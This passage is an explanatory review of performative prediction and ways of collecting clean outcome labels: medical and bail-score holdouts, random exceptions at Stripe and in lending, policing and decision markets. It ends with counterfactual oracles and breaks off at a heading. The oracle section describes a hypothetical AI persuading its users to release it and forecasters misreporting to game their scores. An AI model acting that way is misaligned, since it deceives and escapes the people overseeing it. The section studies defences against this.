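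An exposure log misses people who learn of a forecast secondhand. A subscriber can send a screenshot to a friend or mention the forecast over dinner. A columnist can write that "analysts are nervous about Northgate" without naming the model or giving its number, so a search for reprints finds nothing. If the newspaper sells forecasts through a programming interface, its log lists only the company that bought them, which may show them to thousands of its own clients under another name. The newspaper could require resellers to return their own exposure logs, but no contract would let it log private conversations.

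The log can therefore prove that somebody received a forecast, but not that nobody did. To rule out unlogged exposure to a released forecast, the newspaper would have to account for everyone its readers talked to. For a withheld forecast, it has to account only for the staff and programs with access to the stored copy.

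## Withholding predictions from a random part of the population

A hospital can avoid most of the work of tracing which outcomes its predictor influenced by choosing at random, in advance, which patients will go without a score. Nobody sees a prediction about these patients, called the holdout, so their outcomes are clean labels. Because they are chosen at random, they resemble the patients who do get scores.

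Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out the design for their running example, ASPRE, a pre-eclampsia score that doctors use after an early ultrasound scan to decide who should take aspirin. They use a deliberately exaggerated case to show that naive retraining could make ASPRE worse than no score at all. In this case, a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, but only 2% if almost all of them take aspirin. If ASPRE is retrained after doctors have treated the group, it estimates their risk at 2%. Doctors who trust that figure may stop prescribing aspirin even to women they would once have treated on their own judgment, and the risk rises to perhaps 70%.

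### One update from start to finish

The design divides time into epochs, each lasting as long as one version of the score is in use. In epoch 0, before any score exists, researchers record the scans and outcomes of women under ordinary care. They fit the first version to these data, so it estimates the unread risk f.

In epoch 1, doctors use that version. Near the end of the epoch, the hospital draws a random holdout from the women arriving for their first scan. It computes no score for the women in the holdout, and their doctors decide whether to prescribe aspirin as they would have before ASPRE existed. The hospital still records their scan measurements because the next model needs them. The other women get scores as usual.

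The hospital then fits the second version only to the holdout, leaving out the far larger number of women who had scores. In epoch 2, doctors use the new version for everyone except the women in the next holdout.

The holdout comes late in the epoch because the true risk drifts, and a score trained on recent outcomes is more current. But a pregnancy takes months to produce a label, so in practice the holdout would have to close well before the new version launched. The formal model leaves out this delay.

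For a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest a new version of the predictor every five years. Of the 400,000 pregnancies in that time, about 12,000 (3%) would go without a score. They chose that number to minimize total cases of pre-eclampsia.

### Four strategies and their costs

The paper compares the holdout with two things hospitals already do and with an imaginary ideal.

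| Strategy | What each new version learns from | Who goes without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Recent unread outcomes | The holdout |
| No update | Nothing new; the first version stays in use | Nobody |
| Naive update | Recent outcomes of patients with scores | Nobody |
| Oracle | Recent unread outcomes, obtained for free | Nobody |

The oracle can observe what would have happened to a sample of patients if they had not received a score, and it doesn't have to withhold any scores. No real hospital can do this, but the oracle is a standard for judging the other three.

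The cost of a score ρ is the number of additional events per patient compared with a score that reports f perfectly:

c(ρ) = E[g(X, ρ) − g(X, f)],

where X stands for the patient's characteristics and E for an average over patients. A patient with no score at all has the cost k₁ = E[f(X) − g(X, f)], the reduction in risk that a perfect score would have brought.

The results rest on these assumptions:

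- The unread risk f changes over time, gradually and unpredictably.
- A score fitted to n labels has a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- A perfect score would prevent some events, so k₁ > 0.
- The cost of a score is proportional to its mean squared error, c(ρ) = k₂E[(ρ − f)²].
- Patients arrive at a steady average rate of N per unit of time.

The fourth assumption is the most questionable, because it implies that no score can prevent more events than an exact one. In the earlier example with risks of 50% and 10%, giving everyone a score of 1 would have led to everyone being treated and cut the event rate to 10%. The assumption makes more sense when treatment is scarce. In the ASPRE calculation, only the 10% of women with the highest scores get aspirin, so exaggerating everyone's risk equally would not prevent more events. The authors also show that the main results still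 hold, with some changes, if the cost merely lies between two powers of the error.

Suppose the hospital updates every δ units of time and the risk drifts at a speed of at most α. Leaving out a smaller term, the expected cost of one epoch under the holdout strategy is at most

k₁n + O(δN/n) + δ²Nk₂(2α + α²).

The first term is the harm to the n patients in the holdout. The second comes from fitting the score to a limited number of labels, and the third from drift while a version is in use. If δ is fixed, the sum of the first two grows most slowly when n increases in proportion to √N. A hospital with 10,000 patients per epoch might then withhold 100 scores, and one with a million might withhold 1,000, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

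With this choice the first two terms grow only as √N, while the drift term grows as N. In a large enough population, almost the entire cost comes from drift between updates, and the oracle has that cost too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, for a small enough fixed δ,

E[cost of holdout] / E[cost of oracle] → 1 as N → ∞.

With either no update or a naive update, the same ratio stays above 1 and grows at least as fast as 1/δ² as the interval gets shorter.

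The paper also proves that costs grow at least linearly with N under both of these strategies. The cost of a holdout with a fixed update interval is linear as well, but with a smaller slope. To beat linear growth, the hospital has to update more often as the population grows. If the interval shrinks as N^(−1/3) and each holdout grows as N^(1/3), the total cost grows as N^(2/3). A population eight times as large would then need updates twice as often and holdouts twice as big, and would have four times the cost. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues report the N^(2/3) rate in the abstract of their 2023 preprint, but few hospitals could achieve it, and the paper notes that the European Union requires a new approval for every update.

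### Why more data does not rescue naive retraining

Let D be the mean squared error of the current score, so its patients each have a cost of k₂D. Under the assumptions above, the score lowers the average event rate by k₁ − k₂D. The next version learns g instead of f, so, ignoring drift, its mean squared error is at least the square of that gap. Over two epochs of equal size, the combined cost per patient is at least

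k₂[D + (k₁ − k₂D)²].

A good score prevents many events, which biases the labels used to train the next score, so the first part is small and the second part is large. The two parts can't both be zero. N doesn't appear in the expression, so a larger population doesn't reduce the cost per patient.

In a group of identical patients with f = 0.5, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5, an exact score of 0.5 lowers the event rate to 0.3. Naive retraining then gives a score of 0.3, which is off by 0.2. This error raises the event rate by 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, back to 0.5, so the whole benefit is lost.

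Without drift, the best strategy is to keep the first score and never update it, since it stays accurate and nobody has to go without a score. Naive retraining does badly even without drift. In the paper's simulation, which includes drift, the cost rises gradually if the score is never updated and steeply if it is naively retrained. With the holdout strategy, the cost stays low apart from a spike each time the hospital withholds scores.

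The proof of linear growth also applies to any other strategy whose score has an average error that does not shrink to zero as data accumulates. This is nearly true by definition, because the proof assumes a penalty for error. The stronger claim, that no method can learn f from patients with scores, needs a separate argument.

### Why read risk does not reveal unread risk

Suppose the hospital knows that k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5. It has given every patient in a group a score of 0.5, and 30% of them have had the event. All it knows about f comes from the two cost assumptions, which combine into one equation:

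k₂(f − 0.5)² = k₁ − (f − 0.3).

Both f = 0.5 and f = 0.3 solve the equation. If f is 0.5, the score was right and the doctors prevented 20 events per hundred patients. If f is 0.3, the score was 20 points too high and the doctors' response prevented no events. The hospital should keep the score in the first case and lower it in the second, but its records look the same in both. Recording more patients would only make the 30% figure more precise.

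With two kinds of patient, we have two unknown risks but still only one equation, and the pairs of values that satisfy it form part of a circle. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove more generally that many different risk functions fit the same observations. A holdout resolves the ambiguity directly, because its event rate will be either about 50% or about 30%.

Additional information could also narrow the possibilities. If some doctors never use ASPRE, their patients form a natural holdout, provided that both doctors and patients are typical. That would need checking, since doctors who ignore a score may be unusually experienced or careless. Complete treatment records might also help, if hospitals could keep them.

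### Withholding a risk score from judges

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has withheld scores at random from the judges who decide whether arrested people must pay cash bail. The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

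*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge got a printout of the score and recommendation only if the case number was even. The court numbered cases in the order they arrived and only one clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

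The interim results cover 1,891 people from the first year, counting only each person's first case and following it for 12 months.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

For each of the three outcomes, the first column estimates the unread risk and the second the read risk. The differences are all small enough to be due to chance. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. Judges imposed cash bail about as often in both groups, but when they had the PSA they imposed it more often on the people it flagged. This didn't make their decisions more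 accurate.

If the county had retrained the PSA on all of these cases, the average risk would hardly have changed, but some groups might still have been affected. Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, and opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average.

The clean labels also don't show how people would behave if the judge released them. Judges set bail in both groups, so some people stay in jail, where they can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. The first column therefore gives the risk under judges' ordinary decisions. This is the correct unread risk, but a judge deciding whether to release someone may want to know the risk if that person is released.

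A score can also change many decisions without changing the average outcome much. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The paper's counts imply that judges released about 24% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the PSA and about 18% when they didn't. Yet about 17% of all defendants whose judges saw the PSA and 16% of the others were arrested or cited again within two years, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial assigned defendants rather than cases, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group.

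Dane County stopped collecting clean labels when the trial ended. On January 3, 2020, the county began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Who bears the cost

Withholding a useful score harms some of the people who go without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate this harm for ASPRE with a holdout of 12,684 women, the size given by one of their two methods. They estimate that 2.35% of the women in the holdout would develop pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.03% of the women who have scores, which is about 41 additional cases every five years. The new version of the score benefits women who become pregnant later, because it isn't ready in time for the women who supplied its labels.

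Whether this trade prevents more cases than it causes depends on how badly the old score has aged. Suppose a fresh score spares each patient an average harm v, and an old one has lost a fraction d of that benefit. A holdout of n patients costs nv in total. Not updating costs each of the other N − n patients dv. The holdout therefore does less harm overall if

d > n/(N − n).

For ASPRE the right-hand side is 3.3%, so the holdout would prevent more cases than it caused if drift reduced the old score's benefit by more than that. That is a small loss, but the paper doesn't measure how fast ASPRE is deteriorating.

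A holdout can raise ethical questions even when its overall effect is favorable. Chislett and colleagues point out that beneficence, the duty to act for a patient's good, obliges a doctor to consider an accurate score when one is available. The same principle applied to the whole population supports a holdout, because everyone's scores get worse without clean labels.

Clinical trials usually avoid this conflict by appealing to equipoise, meaning that the medical community is unsure which treatment is better. The Dane County trial fits this model fairly well because it tested whether the PSA helped judges at all. A holdout for updating a proven score doesn't fit, because if the score helps patients there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it. Chislett and colleagues answer that a holdout, unlike a trial, is meant to keep care from getting worse, and that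 the care patients would otherwise get is deteriorating as the score ages.

Consent is harder to obtain than in a trial, because asking for it biases the sample. In the UK a doctor doesn't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but Chislett and colleagues think informed consent may be ethically necessary for withholding a score, because withholding it serves other people's interests. Not telling patients about the holdout is also a problem of honesty, since they could reasonably expect the doctor to use every available tool.

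They compare three ways of choosing the holdout.

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random: chance picks individual patients | Representative labels | Patients don't consent, and those at the same clinic get different care |
| Cluster: chance picks whole hospitals or areas | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care depends on where patients live, and a few areas may not represent the rest |
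| Volunteer: patients agree to go without | Patients consent and can ask for their score at any time | Biased labels, and perhaps too few of them |

A practical advantage of cluster sampling is that doctors treating the holdout need never see any scores. This makes it harder for them to learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without one. Chislett and colleagues think cluster sampling could offer ethical safeguards without much bias if the clusters are well chosen. Asking for volunteers seems the most respectful of patients, but it can put pressure on them. If few people from a minority volunteer, its members may feel they have to give up their own scores so that the next version of the score works for people like them.

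### When one missed warning is intolerable

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding scores looks hard to justify ethically, but argue that a holdout limits the harm to the people in it, whereas every alternative leaves the whole population with worse scores. This argument is convincing for tooth decay, one of their examples, where ordinary care usually catches the problem and a missed case isn't life-threatening.

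A random holdout also works fairly well for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors can look up the scores, which are updated monthly, and decide what to do. Chislett and colleagues think withholding some scores is defensible here because the score is a small part of the doctor's decision and any harm is likely to be slight and slow to appear.

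Chislett and colleagues reject a holdout for the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff automatically. A patient could die because the hospital suppressed an alert, and people this ill can't give meaningful consent. They call a holdout in this setting "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", with or without consent. Exempting high-risk patients wouldn't make the design workable, because the alerts change these patients' outcomes most and clean labels matter most for them.

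Requiring a score for every patient makes k₁ infinite in Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' terms. They concede that a hospital with this requirement must accept an imperfect score. But the break-even condition above doesn't contain v, the harm that a fresh score prevents. If a missed warning is ten times as serious, withholding alerts and letting the model deteriorate each do ten times the harm. Chislett and colleagues similarly observe that the scores most dangerous to withhold are also the most dangerous to get wrong.

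So the number of missed warnings can't by itself justify refusing a holdout. To justify refusing, the hospital has to argue that switching off an alert that would have worked is morally different from failing to improve a model that misses some patients. Many doctors would recognize that difference, since they could name the patient whose alert they suppressed. The hospital also has a practical reason for caution, because it can't easily measure d without clean labels and would therefore be exposing patients to a known danger to fix a problem of unknown size.

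A hospital that refuses to suppress alerts can still collect clean labels from patients who would have had no alerts anyway. For example, it can stagger the launch of a model so that clinics start using it in random order and those still waiting serve as a temporary holdout. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model for emergency admissions in this way. Nobody loses a score they already had, but the holdout stops producing clean labels once every clinic has joined.

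Another option is to retrain on exposed outcomes and accept errors in the safer direction. When the SPARRA team updated the model without a holdout, they gave each patient the higher of the scores from the old version and a naively retrained one. This guards against the false reassurance in the aspirin example, and for sepsis, too many warnings may be better than too few. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this method acceptable for only one update. If the team kept taking the higher score, a patient's score could stay high after the true risk had fallen, and doctors would gradually lose confidence in the warnings.

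## Random exceptions in systems that act on their own predictions

A hospital that withholds a score still learns whether the patient fell ill, but some systems act on their own predictions in ways that prevent the outcome. A payment system doesn't find out whether a payment it declined was fraudulent, and an applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because earlier decisions determine which cases get an outcome label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail decisions as another example.

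When software blocks payments based on a score, the operators have to make random exceptions, letting through some payments that the system would have blocked. Hiding the score from people doesn't help, because the software acts on it whether or not anyone reads it.

### Why Stripe's second fraud model was worse

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk by Michael Manapat (2018), describes how the payments company Stripe ran into this problem. At the end of 2013, his team trained a fraud model on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. They left out November and December because cardholders take time to notice and dispute fraudulent charges. The model did well, and Stripe began blocking every payment with a fraud score above 50.

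A year later the team trained a new model on 2014 data with the same features and algorithm. It performed much worse, both in testing and in production. Manapat didn't think changes in fraudsters' methods explained such a large drop. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the fraud in the new training data was mostly what it had missed. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat warned that a model trained this way becomes biased toward detecting this residual fraud. If it replaces the old model, the kinds of fraud the old one stopped can get through again.

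Stripe's first remedy was to give each payment scoring above 50 a 5% chance of going through anyway. Manapat illustrates it with invented figures for a million payments.

| Fraud score | Payments | Allowed | Fraud among those allowed | Estimated fraud among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 905,000 | 14,000 | 90,000 |

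The 5,000 exceptions are a one-in-twenty sample, so their 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. The model therefore catches about 89% of all fraud (its recall), and about 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent (its precision). Without the exceptions, Stripe would have labels for only the first row and would estimate the fraud rate at 1.1% instead of 9%. Adding the exceptions without weighting them would raise that estimate only to 1.5%. Fraud is much rarer in practice than in this example, at about one payment in a thousand according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

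### Why one exception counts twenty times

Counting each allowed payment 1/p times, where p was its chance of being allowed, is called inverse-probability weighting. Let y be 1 if a payment is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't, and let z be 1 if the payment goes through. The estimate of total fraud adds up zy/p over all payments. Since a random draw sets z to 1 with probability p, whatever y is,

E[zy/p] = p × y/p = y.

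Each payment contributes the right amount on average, so the total is unbiased even if the model is poor. This requires p to be known and greater than zero.

The chance can differ from one payment to the next. In Manapat's worked example it falls as the score rises.

| Payment | Score | Chance of going through | Allowed | Fraud | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
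| 3 | 55 | 0.30 | No | Unknown | None |
| 4 | 65 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 5 | Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Yes | No | 4 |

Stripe can use these weights to compare cutoffs, including ones it has never tried.

| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Raising the cutoff from 50 to 62 would avoid blocking payment 5 without missing any more fraud, but four labels are far too few to justify the change. The same weights go into training the next model, so the log has to include each payment's chance of going through.

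### What rare exceptions cost in precision

A fraudulent payment adds 1/p to the estimate with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is (1 − p)/p. That is 19 when p is 0.05, and 9,999 when p is 0.0001. If the draws are independent, these variances add. With 80,000 frauds above the cutoff, the standard error is about 1,200 when p is 0.05. It would be about 28,000 if p were 0.0001, because the estimate would come from about eight frauds, each counted 10,000 times.

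Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

Those large weights came from letting through very few of the payments with the highest scores. Manapat's reason is that a company has a limited budget for deliberate fraud losses and should spend most of it near the cutoff, where it is least sure of the outcome. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 borderline payments, half of them fraudulent, and 1,000 obvious ones, 99% of them fraudulent. Both policies below let through about 74 fraudulent payments on average.

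| Chance for borderline payments | Chance for obvious payments | Standard error, legitimate payments blocked (true total 510) | Standard error, fraud blocked (true total 1,490) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 98 | 168 |
| 12.4% | 1.25% | 66 | 286 |

Favoring borderline payments gives a better estimate of how many honest customers the filter turns away, which matters most when choosing a cutoff. But it gives a worse estimate of total fraud, and therefore of recall. If each fraud costs the same, giving every payment an equal chance works best for estimating those two.

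A fraudster whose card is declined will often try again. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of being allowed, ten attempts have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Manapat recommends randomizing by checkout session instead, so that all attempts in a session are allowed or blocked together. Stripe's product also let businesses queue risky payments for manual review. If staff see the high score and cancel an order that was allowed as an exception, the prediction has still affected the outcome.

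A later Stripe talk, Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, listed this kind of evaluation among the main problems the company had solved in building its fraud system.

### Loans approved at random

Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the usual way. The random sample therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the random sample was typical, between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

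Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test models, not to train them. When they tested a model only on loans accepted in the usual way, their estimate of its AUROC was typically off by 0.12. They reduced the error to 0.01 by adding refused applicants and simulating those applicants' outcomes from model scores. A lender could use that method without approving anyone at random, but the researchers needed the random loans to show that it worked.

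Without random approvals, it was harder to get better training data. Reweighting the accepted loans to resemble all applicants raised the AUROC only from 0.798 to 0.804. The best method, which guessed labels for some refused applicants, reached 0.817. Reweighting can't supply outcomes for kinds of people the lender never accepted. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova similarly argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

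A random approval gives a clean label only if the score doesn't affect the loan in some other way, such as through the interest rate. Monedo's sample seems to meet this condition, since *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the loans as granted without scoring.

### Doing without random exceptions

Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid deliberate losses. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) first shows how badly a lender can do by ignoring missing labels. In its example, every applicant would repay, but the first model accepts only one kind, which makes up 10% of applicants. Retraining on the accepted loans pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards refusing the other 90%. A model trained on everyone's outcomes would accept all the applicants. The predictions don't change anyone's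 behavior here, so the whole error comes from the missing labels.

Their solution is to assume a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and to train against roughly the worst case within it. The distance between the resulting model and the one that full labels would give is bounded, and the bound tightens as the ranges narrow. In a simulated lending market, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every label. But the lender has to supply the ranges, and if it knows nothing about refused applicants, each range runs from 0 to 1.

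Another approach uses disagreements between decision-makers. An applicant refused by one loan officer might have been accepted by another, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyzes what can be learned from these differences. This is more acceptable than a lottery in bail cases, but it can't help with people every judge would detain.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to get exact answers rather than ranges. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to label someone must be unrelated to the outcome, and everyone must have some chance of being labeled. These assumptions are hard to verify when a judge or loan officer makes the decision. Random exceptions satisfy both by design, provided the operators set each case's chance of being labeled using only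 recorded information and never set it to zero.

### Spam filters and police patrols

Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, recommends a simpler version for filters, in which operators deliver a random 1% of all messages unfiltered and train on that sample. Since every message has the same chance of selection, the sample needs no weights. A filter that would have blocked 75% of spam still blocks at least 74%.

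Google warns that this becomes less viable for filters that block 95% or more of spam, probably because the exceptions then add 19% to the spam that users receive, compared with 3% for a 75% filter. For measuring performance rather than training, Google suggests a much smaller sample, such as 0.1% of traffic, because ten thousand examples are enough for an accurate estimate.

Predictive policing has a similar problem, because officers mostly discover crime where the software sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two districts each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of the incidents recorded so far. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets every patrol.

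Their correction is to discard incidents in proportion to patrols. If a district gets a share s of the visits, the department drops each incident discovered there with probability s. With crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a record on a given day are then

A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)  and  B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s.

The patrol shares cancel, so records accumulate in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. Ensign and colleagues point out that this method is a variant of inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians introduced in 1952. Discarding records wastes more data than weighting them. If one district gets 90% of the patrols and the crime rates are equal, the department throws away 82% of its records. But it can discard records without changing the prediction software.

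In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols. It ended up with all of them until the correction was added, which made its share settle near 56.7%. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system then used in Los Angeles, the correction also worked, but the results were noisier.

These results assume that officers find crime at its true rate and are sent to districts at random. But PredPol ordinarily sent officers to the areas with the highest predictions. A district that never gets a patrol has no discovered incidents to keep or discard, so a department would have to randomize its patrols before the correction could work.

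### Honest forecasts for decisions

Selective labels can also reward a forecaster for misreporting its predictions. If a company scores a fraud filter only on its accuracy for payments the filter allows, the filter can raise its score by blocking payments whose outcomes are hard to predict. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same incentive in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each available action and a decision-maker then chooses one.

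Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays for improvements in accuracy, but only for the forecast about the action the company takes. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the expert falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9.

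The remedy is to choose the action at random and divide the expert's score by the probability of the chosen action. Suppose the company takes the option that looks better with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. An honest expert now expects 0.05 × (2/9)/0.05 = 2/9 from the solar forecast. Lying about wind makes solar more likely to be chosen but reduces the solar score in proportion, so the expected score from the solar forecast is still 2/9. The false wind forecast now loses 0.32 on average, so the liar's expected total is a loss of about 0.10.

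*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proves that such incentives require every action to have some chance of being chosen, and that the market's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the chance of any action can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the energy example, the company invests in solar 5% of the time, and the honest expert then wins or loses 13.3 points. Otherwise the expert gets nothing. If the company reduced the chance of choosing solar to 0.1%, the expert's expected earnings would stay the same, but the amount at stake would rise to 667 points.

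Experts also have to believe that the company will follow through on its random exceptions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers, where the manager must be willing to hire the one expected to be slower. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and doubt that anyone will use such markets in practice without a more believable mechanism. A payment company is in a better position because it makes millions of small decisions and can absorb the losses from a few bad ones.

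Recent work still accepts the basic result. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes randomizing over every action and weighting the scores as exactly the condition that restores honest forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for an alternative because this approach makes payments volatile and requires sometimes choosing actions that look worse. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker can instead ask a single expert to recommend an action and reward honest advice without randomizing, but this doesn't provide an honest forecast for every action.

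## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody read

A decision market gives its experts a reason to report honestly only if the company sometimes takes the option that looks worse. The operators of a question-answering AI can get similar protection with a smaller sacrifice, by sometimes discarding an answer unread. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this for oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. Their counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it scores best by describing what would happen if nobody read it.

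They deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. It may be far more intelligent than its users, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade them to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward would give that answer. The operators could remove this incentive by always switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, but then it would have no incentive to be accurate, which is why they erase answers at random instead.

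### From answer to score

Suppose the newspaper asks an oracle whether depositors will run on Northgate Bank by June 30, and erases 5% of answers (ε = 0.05).

1. The oracle outputs a probability p, and the software stores it where nobody can see it.
2. The software makes a random draw.
3. In 95% of cases, the software gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does the newspaper print p.
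4. In the other 5%, nobody ever sees p. An automated program keeps a copy, waits until June 30, checks a source chosen in advance and scores p against the result.

Let I be 1 if the software erases the answer and 0 if people read it. If y is the result and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(p, y),

and its expected value is

E[R] = ε × E[S(p, y) | erased].

In erased cases p can't affect y, so the expected score is highest when p equals f, the unread risk. Multiplying by ε shrinks every reward in the same proportion, so the best answer doesn't change. In the earlier bank-run example, the oracle's best answer is 0.3, while a forecaster scored on read outcomes does best by answering 0 or 1.

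The oracle gains no reward by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already set to zero whenever people read the answer. When the software erases the answer instead, nobody can act on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a general test for such arguments: a system can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path leads from that thing to the system's reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to the counterfactual oracle in a diagram that shows the read and unread worlds side by side, with an arrow to the reward only from the unread world.

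The argument also requires the oracle to be episodic, meaning it responds only to the reward for the current question. Training might not produce such a system, which is a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They aim instead to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 invented companies, whose profits without a forecast range from 0 to 25. A published forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because the actual profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle's published forecast is 6. They trained a small neural network only on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero.

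Its error on published forecasts didn't. A perfectly trained oracle is 30% too low on each of these, relative to the unread profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. Naive retraining would have ended up at 10.5 for the company that would have made 6, because that forecast is self-consistent.

### What people do after an erasure

The oracle predicts what happens when its answer is missing, which depends partly on how its users react to not having one. If the newspaper's editor responds to every erasure by phoning the bank's regulator, the oracle's answer includes the effect of that call.

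Sometimes the operators have to plan that reaction. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if the operators test the treatment whenever the software erases the answer, because otherwise the scoring program has no outcome to check it against. *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, suggests a similar commitment for choosing among a million research projects. If the answer is erased, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares them. The oracle has to name the team it predicts will beat the others most consistently.

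Such plans are harder to follow when erasures are very rare. *humans get different counterfactuals* warns that people may take an improbable event as proof that their models are wrong and behave erratically, or may override it. A newspaper can treat a blank as routine if it erases one forecast in twenty, but probably not if it erases one in a million.

### The same idea without a reward

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that a plain sequence predictor could work without one. It predicts the next observation from a history h of past observations and predictions. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the history. The predictor always outputs its best prediction given h followed by e, as if that prediction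 were certain to be erased.

The operators have to make sure that no information about the prediction leaks out. If they succeed, then for any next observation o and any two predictions p and p′,

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

They can also run the predictor without e and compare the outputs. For the newspaper's banks, a well-trained predictor would output 0.3 with the message and could output 0.5, the self-consistent forecast, without it. The gap suggests that publishing the forecast could greatly change the outcome.

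A predictor with a good causal model of the world might not need real erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the model it uses for planning. Everyone still gets an answer, but the operators get no clean labels to check the model against.

### Random training episodes

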